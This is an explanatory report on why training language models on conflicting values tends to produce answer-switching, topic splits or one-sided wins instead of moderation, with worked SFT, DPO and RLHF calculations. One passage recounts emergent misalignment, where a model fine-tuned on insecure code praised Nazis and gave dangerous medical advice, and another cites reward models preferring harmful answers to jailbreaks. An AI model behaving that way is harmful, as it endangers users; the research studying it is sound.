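# Training a Language Model on Conflicting Values: Why Mixed Data Can Produce Switching Instead of Moderation

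## What happens when a model is trained on values that conflict?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a probability distribution, which it computes from the prompt and the text so far. The model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on much smaller datasets so that it answers questions, follows instructions and favours some kinds of answer over others. These datasets come from many people and sources, which do not all favour the same values. Annotators disagree, for instance, about whether a model should answer a question about drugs frankly or refuse.

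A model trained on two conflicting sets of values may end up between them. It may also give one side's answer in one reply and the other side's in the next, follow one side on some subjects and the other on different subjects, switch back and forth during training, or adopt one side almost everywhere. The result depends partly on the training method and partly on how the data conflict.

### How training changes a model

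The open model Olmo 3 shows roughly how training stages are usually ordered and how large they are. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), its developers pretrained the 7-billion-parameter version on 6 trillion tokens, then trained it on another 100 billion in a stage called midtraining. For the variant that reasons before it answers, they then used supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million examples, preference optimisation on about 200,000 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning.

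Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Given a prompt x and a written answer y, it adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise the probability that the model assigns to each token of y given everything before it. It does this by minimising −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the model's probability and the sum runs over the tokens of the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, calls this a per-token update. The formula has no term that marks an answer as bad. If two examples give opposed answers to the same prompt, SFT pushes up the probability of both, and since probabilities sum to one, raising one takes probability from the other.

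Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Lambert explains that preference methods compare whole answers and also show the model what to avoid, which SFT does not. The common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. When two annotators disagree about a pair, they produce two training examples with the same text but swapped labels, which push the model in opposite directions.

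Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on answers it generates itself. A program samples several answers, scores each one, and raises the probability of those that scored well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. In other setups it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same question (*WildTrace*, 2026). *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies training methods mainly by where the answers come from. SFT and the usual form of DPO learn from supplied answers, while RL learns from the model's own. SFT can therefore teach a stance that the model would almost never have produced on its own, whereas RL mostly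 strengthens stances that already appear in its samples.

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and proposes one. In this report, midtraining means training on documents after pretraining and before developers teach the model to act as an assistant. These documents can express values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which developers write many synthetic documents about the rules or motives they want the model to have, hoping the documents will shape what it later learns from examples.

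Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on narrow bad examples. In the original case, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The effect holds across model families and sizes, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of this broad generalisation as still contested. Dubiński and colleagues call it "conditional misalignment" when the bad behaviour appears only on prompts that resemble the bad training examples. This research is relevant to value conflict because it includes controlled experiments on mixing opposed data. But those experiments mix harmful examples with benign ones, and training on two values that reasonable people hold may not have the same effect.

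### A running example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an assistant on two value signals, which are sets of training examples that each consistently favour one value or stance. In Signal A, the assistant always recommends the cheapest option, and all the examples are shopping questions about kettles, phone contracts and winter coats. In Signal B, it always puts animal welfare first, and all the examples are questions about food, such as what to cook for guests or which fish to order. Shopping is therefore Signal A's home topic, and food is Signal B's. The developer shuffles the two signals into one dataset, with half the examples from each, so the mixing fraction is 50%.

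Then a user asks, "Should I buy the cheaper battery-cage eggs?" The question is about both shopping and food. The answer is yes if the choice is based on price, but no if it is based on the welfare of the hens, which spend their lives in small wire cages.

A neutral prompt, meaning a test question outside both home topics, is also useful. One example is "Should the town poison its rats, or pay more for live traps?" The question isn't about shopping or food, but price and animal welfare still favor different answers, so the model's answer gives some indication of which signal has spread beyond the topic where the model learned it.

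### Three kinds of conflict

The most direct conflict is opposite answers to the same prompt. The developer could put the egg question into the training set a hundred times, with "yes" as the answer in fifty copies and "no" in the other fifty. The model would then have no way to determine from the prompt which answer to give. Such contradictions do occur in ordinary SFT data. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (2026) describes datasets that pair nearly identical inputs with contradictory labels, and reports that sorting the conflicting examples into separate batches raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.3% to 85.1%. This gain in task performance does not settle how a model should answer the egg question, which may have no correct label.

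In the running example as first described, the opposed principles apply to different topics, so no training example contradicts another. The model can fit all of them by learning to decide by price for shopping questions and by welfare for food questions, but the data don't determine what it should do when a question is about both. Dubiński and colleagues built a real dataset with this structure, in which recipes contained poison if and only if they contained fish.

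A developer can also train a model on conflicting values in successive stages, first thrift and then animal welfare, perhaps with a different method for each. Baines and colleagues ran experiments similar to the egg question. Their models act as dispatchers who choose a crew for a trading voyage, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest. Some models first went through midtraining on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest crew was also the one that the charter favoured. On test cases where the charter favoured a more expensive crew, such a model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

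These conflicts can occur together. In another run, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the midtrained models on a set in which 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured the cheapest crew and the rest fitted both. This weakened whichever motive the models had learned in midtraining. Several quite different models could all show this weaker average preference.

### Five possible outcomes

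A moderate stance is a position between the two trained ones that the model takes consistently across answers. The example model might always recommend free-range eggs when they cost a little more and cage eggs when the price difference is large.

In answer-to-answer switching, a model given the same prompt repeatedly takes one side in some answers and the other side in the rest. Each answer is as extreme as the training examples, but the answers look moderate on average, so a researcher who records only the average can't tell switching from moderation.

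With a topic split, the model follows one signal on some topics and the opposed signal on others. For example, it chooses a kettle based on price and a dinner based on animal welfare. It could answer the egg question on either basis, depending on whether the wording is closer to a shopping list or to a recipe.

In training oscillation, the model's stance swings back and forth between successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers save at intervals during training. Depending on which checkpoint a developer stopped at, the released assistant would prioritize either saving money or the welfare of hens.

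In a one-sided win, one signal sets the model's stance nearly everywhere. If Signal A wins, the assistant recommends the cheapest chicken, even though every food example in its training prioritized animal welfare.

| Outcome | Egg question, asked ten times | Rat question, asked ten times | Egg question at successive checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate stance | The same compromise every time | A similar compromise every time | Settles on the compromise |
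| Answer-to-answer switching | Some answers for cage eggs, the rest against | Some answers for poison, the rest for traps | Settles on a mixture of answers |
| Topic split | One side, though new wording may reverse it | One side, perhaps that of the more similar home topic | Settles on one side for each wording |
| Training oscillation | Possibly one side every time | Possibly one side every time | Moves from one side to the other and back |
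| One-sided win for Signal A | Cage eggs every time | Poison every time | Settles on cage eggs |

The rows are idealised. A real model could split cleanly by topic on kettles and dinners but still switch from one answer to the next on eggs.

People use the word "oscillation" for answer-to-answer switching, topic splits and training oscillation, which have largely different causes. Switching comes from sampling, because the finished model gives substantial probability to both answers and a random draw picks one. In a topic split, the prompt determines which side the model takes, so the same wording keeps producing the same side. Training oscillation comes from successive weight updates that move the model towards one side and then back towards the other. Making the assistant always pick its most probable token will hide the switching, but the topic split will remain, and the assistant will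 still answer differently about eggs when they appear in a recipe.

### How much conflict real data contain

Developers usually introduce conflicting values unintentionally, through the training data, and human ratings are one well-documented source. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how often annotators contradict themselves in two datasets: PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. They counted a contradiction whenever one person's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found contradictions in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a polite offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

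Both percentages are less precise than they look. The PluriHarms figure rests on only seven pairs of prompts, and four of these differ in substance, so a 15-point gap may be reasonable. The other three pairs make the same request in different words, yet 16.7% of their comparisons differed by more than 30 points, which is harder to justify. For PRISM, a robustness check on a much larger set of 43,933 pairs gives a rate of about 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

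In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. The contradictions therefore don't simply cancel out, and pooling everyone's ratings makes the result more permissive.

Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how often annotators contradict one another. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of each of 150 prompts and found that opinions varied most on prompts of middling to high harmfulness. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, but demographic and psychological traits alone explained only about 2% of the variance.

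*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which dates back to 2024, counted how often people disagreed when comparing the same two answers. Annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs on which everybody saw a tie or only a slight difference. These rates overstate how much value conflict such data contain, because most of the disagreement had little to do with values. In a hand-labelled sample, the length of the answer played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while refusals on safety grounds played a part in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements and none of those in HelpSteer2.

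Even so, standard methods handle these disagreements badly. Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on the two datasets and found that the models favoured one answer about as decisively on disputed pairs as on pairs where the annotators agreed. This held even when the training data included every individual vote and not just the majority's choice. A language model trained by RL against such a reward model gets a score that favours one side and doesn't reflect the split vote.

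## Why does training not reward a middle position?

Suppose a hundred people answer the egg question. Sixty say to buy the cheaper battery-cage eggs, and forty say to buy free-range eggs. Nobody suggests a compromise, such as paying for free-range only when the price difference is small. A developer trains a model on all hundred answers, and nothing in the prompt shows who is answering. For each training method, one can calculate the optimum, the behaviour that a sufficiently flexible model would reach if training ran to completion. None of these optima is a compromise, but they differ in how often the model gives the minority answer.

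### Supervised fine-tuning copies the split

SFT minimises cross-entropy loss. If the model gives probability q to "cheaper" and 1 − q to "free-range", its average loss over the hundred answers is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). The slope is zero when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The best possible model therefore reproduces the 60/40 split, with a loss of 0.673 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Jo (2026) makes the general point in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* that cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so it is lowest when the model's distribution matches that of the data.

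Small errors in the split raise the loss only slightly. A model that answers 50/50 has a loss of 0.693, only 0.020 above the minimum. The loss is much higher when the model is one-sided. It is 1.58 for a 98/2 split, and infinite if the model gives the minority answer no probability.

Suppose the model gives half its probability to a compromise and splits the other half 30/20 between the two answers in the training data. Each of those answers is now half as probable as before, so the loss rises by ln 2, or 0.693 nats, to 1.366. In general, giving a share c of the probability to the compromise adds −ln(1 − c) to the loss. The increase is the same whether that share goes to a sensible compromise or to unrelated text, because neither appears in the data.

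Conflicting data does average out when a model is trained to output a single number and minimise squared error. Suppose the hundred people had instead written down how many extra pence they would pay for free-range eggs, with sixty writing 0 and forty writing 100. Such a model does best by answering 40 pence, the mean, although nobody wrote that. Its average squared error is then 2,400, compared with 4,000 for always answering 0 and 6,000 for always answering 100. A language model trained by SFT on the same replies would write "0" in 60% of its answers and "100" in the other 40%.

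Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of the squared-error result. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's judgements but the model can't see, such as who is answering. A model that learns ratings by least squares learns the average rating across hidden contexts. They also show that learning from comparisons, the usual way to train reward models, does not average in this way.

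### Answers commit to a side early

Compromise is even less likely because a language model samples one token at a time. Suppose the sixty answers begin with "Yes" and the forty with "No". The optimal model then assigns a probability of 60% to "Yes" as the first token and 40% to "No". Every training answer that begins with "Yes" goes on to recommend the cheaper eggs, so once the model has sampled "Yes", it does the same with a probability close to 100%.

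The first token affects the rest of the answer, so Jo gave errors on it 5, 10 or 20 times the weight of errors on later tokens when training a model on open-ended questions. If an answer opens with a neutral phrase or reasoning, the choice comes later, but the same calculation applies at the token where the two sets of training answers diverge.

The sampling settings can then remove the minority answer altogether. Developers often run models at a temperature T below 1, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the answer is a single yes-or-no token, a temperature of 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into 69/31, and a temperature of 0.2 turns it into 88/12. If the program always picks the most likely token, the split becomes 100/0, and the model looks as if it had learned only one of the two values.

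### Preference optimisation enlarges the majority

Now suppose the hundred people compare two existing answers instead of writing their own, and sixty prefer the one that recommends the cheaper eggs. DPO trains on these comparisons, measuring the model's change from a starting model, which is usually the result of SFT. Let Δ be the change in the log-odds of the cheaper-eggs answer against the free-range one, where the log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. DPO predicts that a person prefers the cheaper-eggs answer with probability σ(βΔ), where β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

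The loss is then −0.6 ln σ(βΔ) − 0.4 ln(1 − σ(βΔ)). This has the same form as the SFT loss, but the model is now predicting votes. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) accordingly treats DPO as binary logistic prediction, with the log-odds of the preference as the ideal predictor. For a share p of people who prefer one answer, the optimum is

βΔ = ln(p/(1 − p)).

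For p = 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.405. With β at 0.1, a common choice, Δ is 4.05, which multiplies the odds of the cheaper answer by about 58. If the starting model gave the two answers equal probability, the trained model gives the cheaper one a probability of about 98%, even though it correctly predicts that only 60% of the vote favors it.

The table shows the optimum for other cases. Each percentage is the cheaper answer's share of the combined probability the model gives the two answers.

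| People who prefer "cheaper" | Share in the starting model | After DPO, β = 0.1 | After DPO, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 51% | 50% | 60% | 52% |
| 60% | 50% | 98% | 69% |
| 60% | 10% | 87% | 20% |
| 60% | 1% | 37% | 2% |

When annotators are evenly split, their comparisons cancel out on average and the starting odds don't change, although individual updates can push the weights back and forth. An assistant that leaned 90/10 before training still leans 90/10 afterwards, whatever the annotators intended. When the split is uneven, β determines how much training amplifies it. At β = 1 with even starting odds, the model would reproduce a 60/40 vote exactly.

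DPO treats a compromise differently than SFT does. Its loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in each pair, so it neither rewards nor penalises a compromise that appears in none of the pairs. The probability of that compromise then depends on the starting model and on the side effects of training on other answers.

This calculation assumes that the model can fit every pair independently. Real networks use the same weights for many answers, so the result also depends on how often each pair appears in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. When the data contained 50 comparisons of the first answer with the third and 5 of each other pair, DPO gave the second answer, which is the best, 21% of the probability, the lowest share of the three. With 10 comparisons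 of each pair, the second answer got 48%, the highest share.

The two-step method, RLHF, has the same optimum in the two-answer case. A reward model fitted to the 60/40 vote scores the cheaper answer 0.405 higher than the other. Reinforcement learning then maximises the expected score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from the starting model's. At the optimum, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). With β at 0.1 and even starting odds, the cheaper answer again has a probability of 98%.

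Here, only the KL penalty keeps the model giving the minority answer at all. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a vote of 51 to 49, maximising the reward without a penalty makes the model give the majority's answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse". Xiao and colleagues, who introduced the term, use it for a different case, in which the penalty is present but the starting model gives one of the two answers almost no probability. The penalty then preserves that imbalance, and the minority view disappears even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

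They found that such imbalances are common. When they drew two random answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B or OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every token. The finding is less alarming for values because it concerns individual texts. A stance can be worded in thousands of ways, and the odds between two stances, each summed over all its wordings, may be much less extreme.

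To fix this, Xiao and colleagues also propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, chosen so that the optimum matches the vote. For Llama-2-7B, this reduced the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's from 2.23 to 1.57 on their measure. But a model that matched perfectly on the egg question would still switch from answer to answer, with "cheaper" in 60% of them.

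### A compromise can win if people get to judge it

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, which may include a compromise. Suppose the score is the average of everybody's ratings. The sixty price-minded people rate the cheaper answer 1 and the free-range answer 0, and the other forty do the reverse, so the averages are 0.6 and 0.4. If both groups rate the compromise at 0.7, it has the highest average, but if both rate it at 0.5, it scores below the cheaper answer. In this example, a compromise scores highest only if its average exceeds the majority's share of the population, which becomes harder as the majority grows.

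Even when a compromise has the highest average reward, training doesn't necessarily produce a moderate model. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that when training maximizes average reward with a KL penalty of weight β, each answer's optimal probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(average reward/β). If the three egg answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the compromise, rated 0.7, ends up with 71% of the probability, the cheaper-eggs answer with 26% and the free-range answer with 4%. If the compromise starts at 1% and the other two share the rest equally, it reaches only about 5%.

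Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Personalized Soups* that RLHF implicitly maximises a sum of separate rewards, for qualities such as helpfulness and kindness, and objected that a sum can't model conflicting objectives. But ordinary RLHF data lack the ratings needed to calculate a sum or an average, because they record which answer a person preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average rating from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

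Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, which is the average probability, across the other answers, that a randomly chosen person prefers a given answer. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. A minority of users badly need this information. Leaving out the grant has the higher Borda count, even though mentioning it has the greater average benefit.

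On the egg question, suppose the price-minded people rank the cheaper answer first, the compromise second and the free-range answer last, the other group ranks them in reverse, and everyone votes according to their ranking. The cheaper answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the compromise 50% and the free-range answer 40%. The compromise comes second however much people like it, because their votes don't measure how strongly they feel.

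How strongly people feel affects the result only if their votes are somewhat random. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard assumption in this field, a person is more likely to pick the answer they rate higher the larger the gap between their two ratings. Under this model, a compromise that both groups rate at 0.7 beats the cheaper answer in 52% of comparisons and the free-range answer in 57%, so it ranks first.

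Shirali and colleagues apply the Borda result to DPO and describe a case of what they call "mediocrity promotion", in which DPO ranks a middle option too highly. One group of people rates long summaries 4, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. A second group of the same size rates short summaries 4, medium ones 1 and long ones 0. A third group rates medium summaries 1 and the others 0. Long and short summaries both have a higher average rating than medium ones, yet DPO ranks medium ones first.

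Medium summaries win by a tiny margin in this example, with 50.3% of their comparisons. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the DPO optimum is 36% medium, 32% short and 32% long summaries. The optimum for average reward is 49% short, 49% long and 2% medium. Both models would switch from answer to answer, the DPO model among all three lengths and the other mostly between short and long.

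The ranking also depends on which answers the developer happened to include. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is best, and a third answer is available. Raising the third answer's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the order in which DPO ranks the other two. They found the same sensitivity in a calculation based on a Pew Research Center survey, in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle as their next purchase, from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The Borda count ranked C first, although it was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and people who lean towards neither party. D had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each option appeared in the comparisons moved C out of first place.

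A reward model trained on two conflicting objectives can look moderate only because its results are averaged over many prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness and 25.1% for the model trained on both. On each prompt, the combined model scored one of the two answers higher, so an assistant trained to maximise its scores would give a harmful answer to some of the prompts and a safe answer to the rest.

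### Trained models partly match the theory

Jo tested whether fine-tuning can make a model reproduce the distribution of people's answers. The main dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, with the percentage of people who chose each option. Jo fine-tuned the small model Llama-3.2 1B Instruct on 70% of the questions, using cross-entropy against these percentages. Jo measured success by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move, and how far along the scale of options, to turn the model's distribution into the human one.

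Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had not seen. The single best temperature for the original model reduced the distance only to 0.17, so fine-tuning did more than make the model less certain. Choosing a separate temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing the human answers in advance.

The fit was much worse when the model had to write its own answers. Jo tested this with questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, which a panel of 100 people had answered. Jo generated 100 answers to each question, grouped those with similar meanings and compared them with the panel's. After fine-tuning, the total variation distance (the share of probability in the wrong place) was still 0.67 on new questions, 0.07 lower than before. On 20% of these questions,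 none of the model's answers matched any of the panel's. After training on these short answers, the model also cut off about one in three short stories and told jokes without a punchline.

This is a workshop paper on one small model. Jo trained it on the percentages themselves, whereas ordinary SFT data, like the egg example, contain individual answers that contradict one another. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of training directly, using 12 models with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters. The task was to generate a random number from a named distribution. One version of the training used the exact probabilities, while the other repeated the same prompt with different sampled numbers as the answer, much like the hundred egg answers.

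Both versions reduced the error by a median factor of two to four on kinds of distribution that the models had not trained on, and the two were statistically indistinguishable when given the same amount of training. Some of these distributions had two, three or four separate peaks, although no training distribution had more than one peak inside its range. Distributions with several peaks are the relevant case for value conflict, because the average of a two-peaked distribution lies between the peaks, where there are few or no correct answers. However, these prompts explicitly asked for randomness, and a person asking about eggs does not.

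Training on survey data led to a similar improvement on a larger scale. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned models on 3,362 survey questions and the distribution of answers to them in different population groups. This reduced the gap between the models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement carried over to surveys not in the training data.

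In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest comparison of SFT and DPO on conflicting opinions. They built dialogues from surveys on global issues in the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. In each dialogue, the model states how far it agrees, then writes a reply that expresses this opinion. In the DPO pairs, the preferred answers followed the distribution of opinions in the country, and the rejected answers expressed opinions chosen at random.

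On the American data, Pythia-2.8B's distance from the survey distribution was 0.122 after SFT and 0.352 after DPO, where zero is a perfect match. SFT also matched the survey more closely than DPO in the other two countries and with a smaller model, GPT-2 Large. The distance rose quickly at the start of DPO training. On pairs in which the preferred answer expressed the least common opinion, the models ranked the rejected answer higher, and this got worse as training continued. These results fit the theory, although both models are old and small by current standards.

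Today's assistants probably start from more lopsided odds than the even odds in the egg example. Baldelli and colleagues asked Gemma-3-27B, before giving it any extra training, for a random name, city, food or similar item 100 times per prompt, and on average only 5.8% of its answers were distinct. Training on sampled numbers raised this to 30%. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made models' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy in every language tested. The questions were factual and had one correct answer, so the result doesn't measure how models handle opinions, but it is a reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning brings a model's probabilities close to the theoretical optimum.

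### Where moderation could still come from

The simplest way to produce moderation is to train on moderate answers. If twenty of the hundred people had recommended a compromise, the SFT optimum would assign that compromise a probability of 20%. The model would recommend it consistently only if nearly all of the people had done so.

A model can also give a middle answer that was not in the data for that question. Yao and colleagues give an example from a survey question about the European Union's response to climate change. The options ranged from "very good job" to "very bad job" with no neutral choice, and 56% of people chose "somewhat good job". GPT-2 Large trained with DPO answered "about right". This may have happened because DPO neither rewards nor penalizes answers that are in none of the pairs, and "about right" was an option for other questions. But this is a single output, and the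 reply that followed it praised the EU's "great strides", so it is weak evidence of a moderate stance.

Real moderation is most plausible on questions that the training data don't cover. Suppose a model already represents something like an exchange rate between animal suffering and money, and uses it to answer many different questions. Training on thrift might lower this rate and training on animal welfare might raise it, leaving it somewhere in the middle. The model would then consistently answer the rat question by recommending traps when they cost a little more than poison, and poison when traps cost a lot more. Cross-entropy doesn't rule this out, because no training example specifies the answer to the rat question.

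The same mechanism wouldn't work for the egg question with its hundred contradictory answers. With a fixed exchange rate, the model would give the same reply every time and contradict at least forty of the hundred answers, so further training would push it back towards the 60/40 split. If moderation arises this way, it should therefore appear on neutral prompts before it appears on prompts where the data directly conflict.

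This remains a conjecture. The closest evidence is another experiment by Jo, who fine-tuned the model on survey questions about one topic, such as politics or religion, and tested it on seven others. The spread of the model's answers moved closer to the spread among people for almost every combination of topics, and most of all for related ones, such as training on politics and testing on trust in institutions. What the model learned about one topic therefore affected its answers on others, but a model that switches sides in the right proportions would also do well on this measure.

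## Does the model swing back and forth while it is being trained?

Training approaches the optima in the previous section through thousands of small weight updates, each based on a batch of examples. These updates could repeatedly carry the model past the balance point. Theory and experiments on other kinds of data suggest that this happens under some conditions. A limited search found no study that recorded a model's stance on a value swinging between checkpoints, so oscillation remains a prediction for training on values.

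### How one signal undoes the other's progress

The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Let g_A be the gradient of the loss on Signal A (thrift) and g_B the gradient of the loss on Signal B (animal welfare). A step of size η on a batch from Signal A alone changes the loss on Signal B by about −η g_A·g_B, where g_A·g_B is the inner product, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two gradients. When the inner product is negative, which is called gradient conflict, the step lowers the loss on thrift examples but raises it on welfare examples. The next batch from Signal B then reverses part of the change.

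On the egg question, the examples still push the model in opposite directions at the optimum. If the model gives "cheaper" a probability of q, each "cheaper" example pushes the log-odds of that answer up in proportion to 1 − q, and each "free-range" example pushes them down in proportion to q. At the 60/40 optimum, sixty upward pushes of 0.4 balance forty downward pushes of 0.6 over the whole dataset, but the pushes may not balance within a batch. A batch of ten with eight "cheaper" answers gives a net push of 2.0 upwards, and one with four gives 2.0 downwards.

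Shuffling makes very lopsided batches rare. If half the dataset comes from each signal, about 98% of batches of 32 examples contain between 10 and 22 from Signal A. Some training methods also modify conflicting gradients before each update.

Gradient conflict is common even in ordinary text. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and measured how far the changes in loss on individual tokens cancelled out, from 0 (every token's loss moves in the same direction) to 1 (increases and decreases cancel completely). The figure rose from about 0.5 to 0.95 early in training, just as progress slowed abruptly. This rise cut the rate of improvement about tenfold, while smaller changes in individual tokens' losses cut it by a factor of only 1.5. The models still improved,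 so even severe conflict can slow training without reversing it.

### A parameter with two targets

Suppose a model has a single parameter w. Its loss on Signal A is (a/2)(w − 1)² and its loss on Signal B is (a/2)(w + 1)², so Signal A pulls w towards +1 and Signal B pulls it towards −1. The curvature a determines how steeply each loss rises away from its target. The gradients conflict only when w is between the two targets. The average loss is lowest at w = 0.

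Each step moves w a fraction ηa of the way to the current target. If the two signals take turns, w settles into a cycle between +c and −c. A step from −c starts at a distance of 1 + c from the target at +1 and shrinks that distance to (1 − ηa)(1 + c). In a steady cycle this must equal 1 − c, which gives

c = ηa/(2 − ηa).

With ηa = 0.1, c is about 0.05, so w stays close to the middle. If the data instead come in blocks of 50 steps, each block multiplies w's distance from that block's target by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. By the same reasoning, c is then about 0.99, and w moves almost all the way to each target in turn.

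The table shows the typical distance of w from zero, which is c for the first three rows and the standard deviation for the random orders.

| Order of the data | ηa = 0.01 | ηa = 0.1 | ηa = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating at every step | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Blocks of 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Blocks of 50 steps | 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Random, one example per step | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
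| Random, 32 examples per step | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Shuffling the data and taking small steps reduce the swing that large steps and long blocks of examples from one signal produce. Training on one example at a time in random order is less steady than strict alternation, because random order includes runs of examples from the same signal, but larger batches remove most of the difference. Developers usually reduce the step size towards the end of training, which shrinks any swing that remains with shuffled data.

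*Reawakening knowledge* (2024) tested a fixed order on a real language model, with documents in place of values. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1B on 100 documents, one after another, five times in the same order. The loss on a document rose as the model forgot it while training on the others, as the example would predict. But the loss began to fall again shortly before that document's next turn, which the example can't explain. When the researchers shuffled the other documents on each pass, this early recovery disappeared, and the loss on the first document kept rising until its turn came.

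### Opposing signals in image classifiers

The most detailed account of such swings is an older study, *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization* (Rosenfeld and Risteski, 2023), which mostly examines small image networks. Rosenfeld and Risteski trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures. They computed every update from the whole training set, so chance differences between batches could not have caused the swings. At various points in training, they picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and grouped them by eye.

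Many of these images formed pairs of groups that share a conspicuous feature but have different labels. One pair has planes in one group and birds and other things in the other, all against a blue sky. Another pair consists of cars and trucks, which both have wheels and headlights. If the network treats sky as evidence of a plane, its loss falls on the plane images and rises by a similar amount on the other images with blue sky.

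Early in training, the network can't yet distinguish a bird from a plane by its shape, so it relies on the sky and gives each label a probability roughly equal to its share of the pictures with sky. This balance is like the 60/40 optimum for eggs. Further training amplifies the features the network uses, so the same size of weight change affects its predictions more. Eventually an ordinary update overshoots the balance point, making "plane" more probable for every picture with sky, and the next update makes it less probable. The loss on planes in the sky and the loss on other sky pictures jump in opposite directions with each update, and the jumps grow.

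Because these pictures are a small part of the dataset, the overall loss hardly changes at first, but it eventually spikes. Then either the network relies less on the sky, or the weights jump to a different region where training continues.

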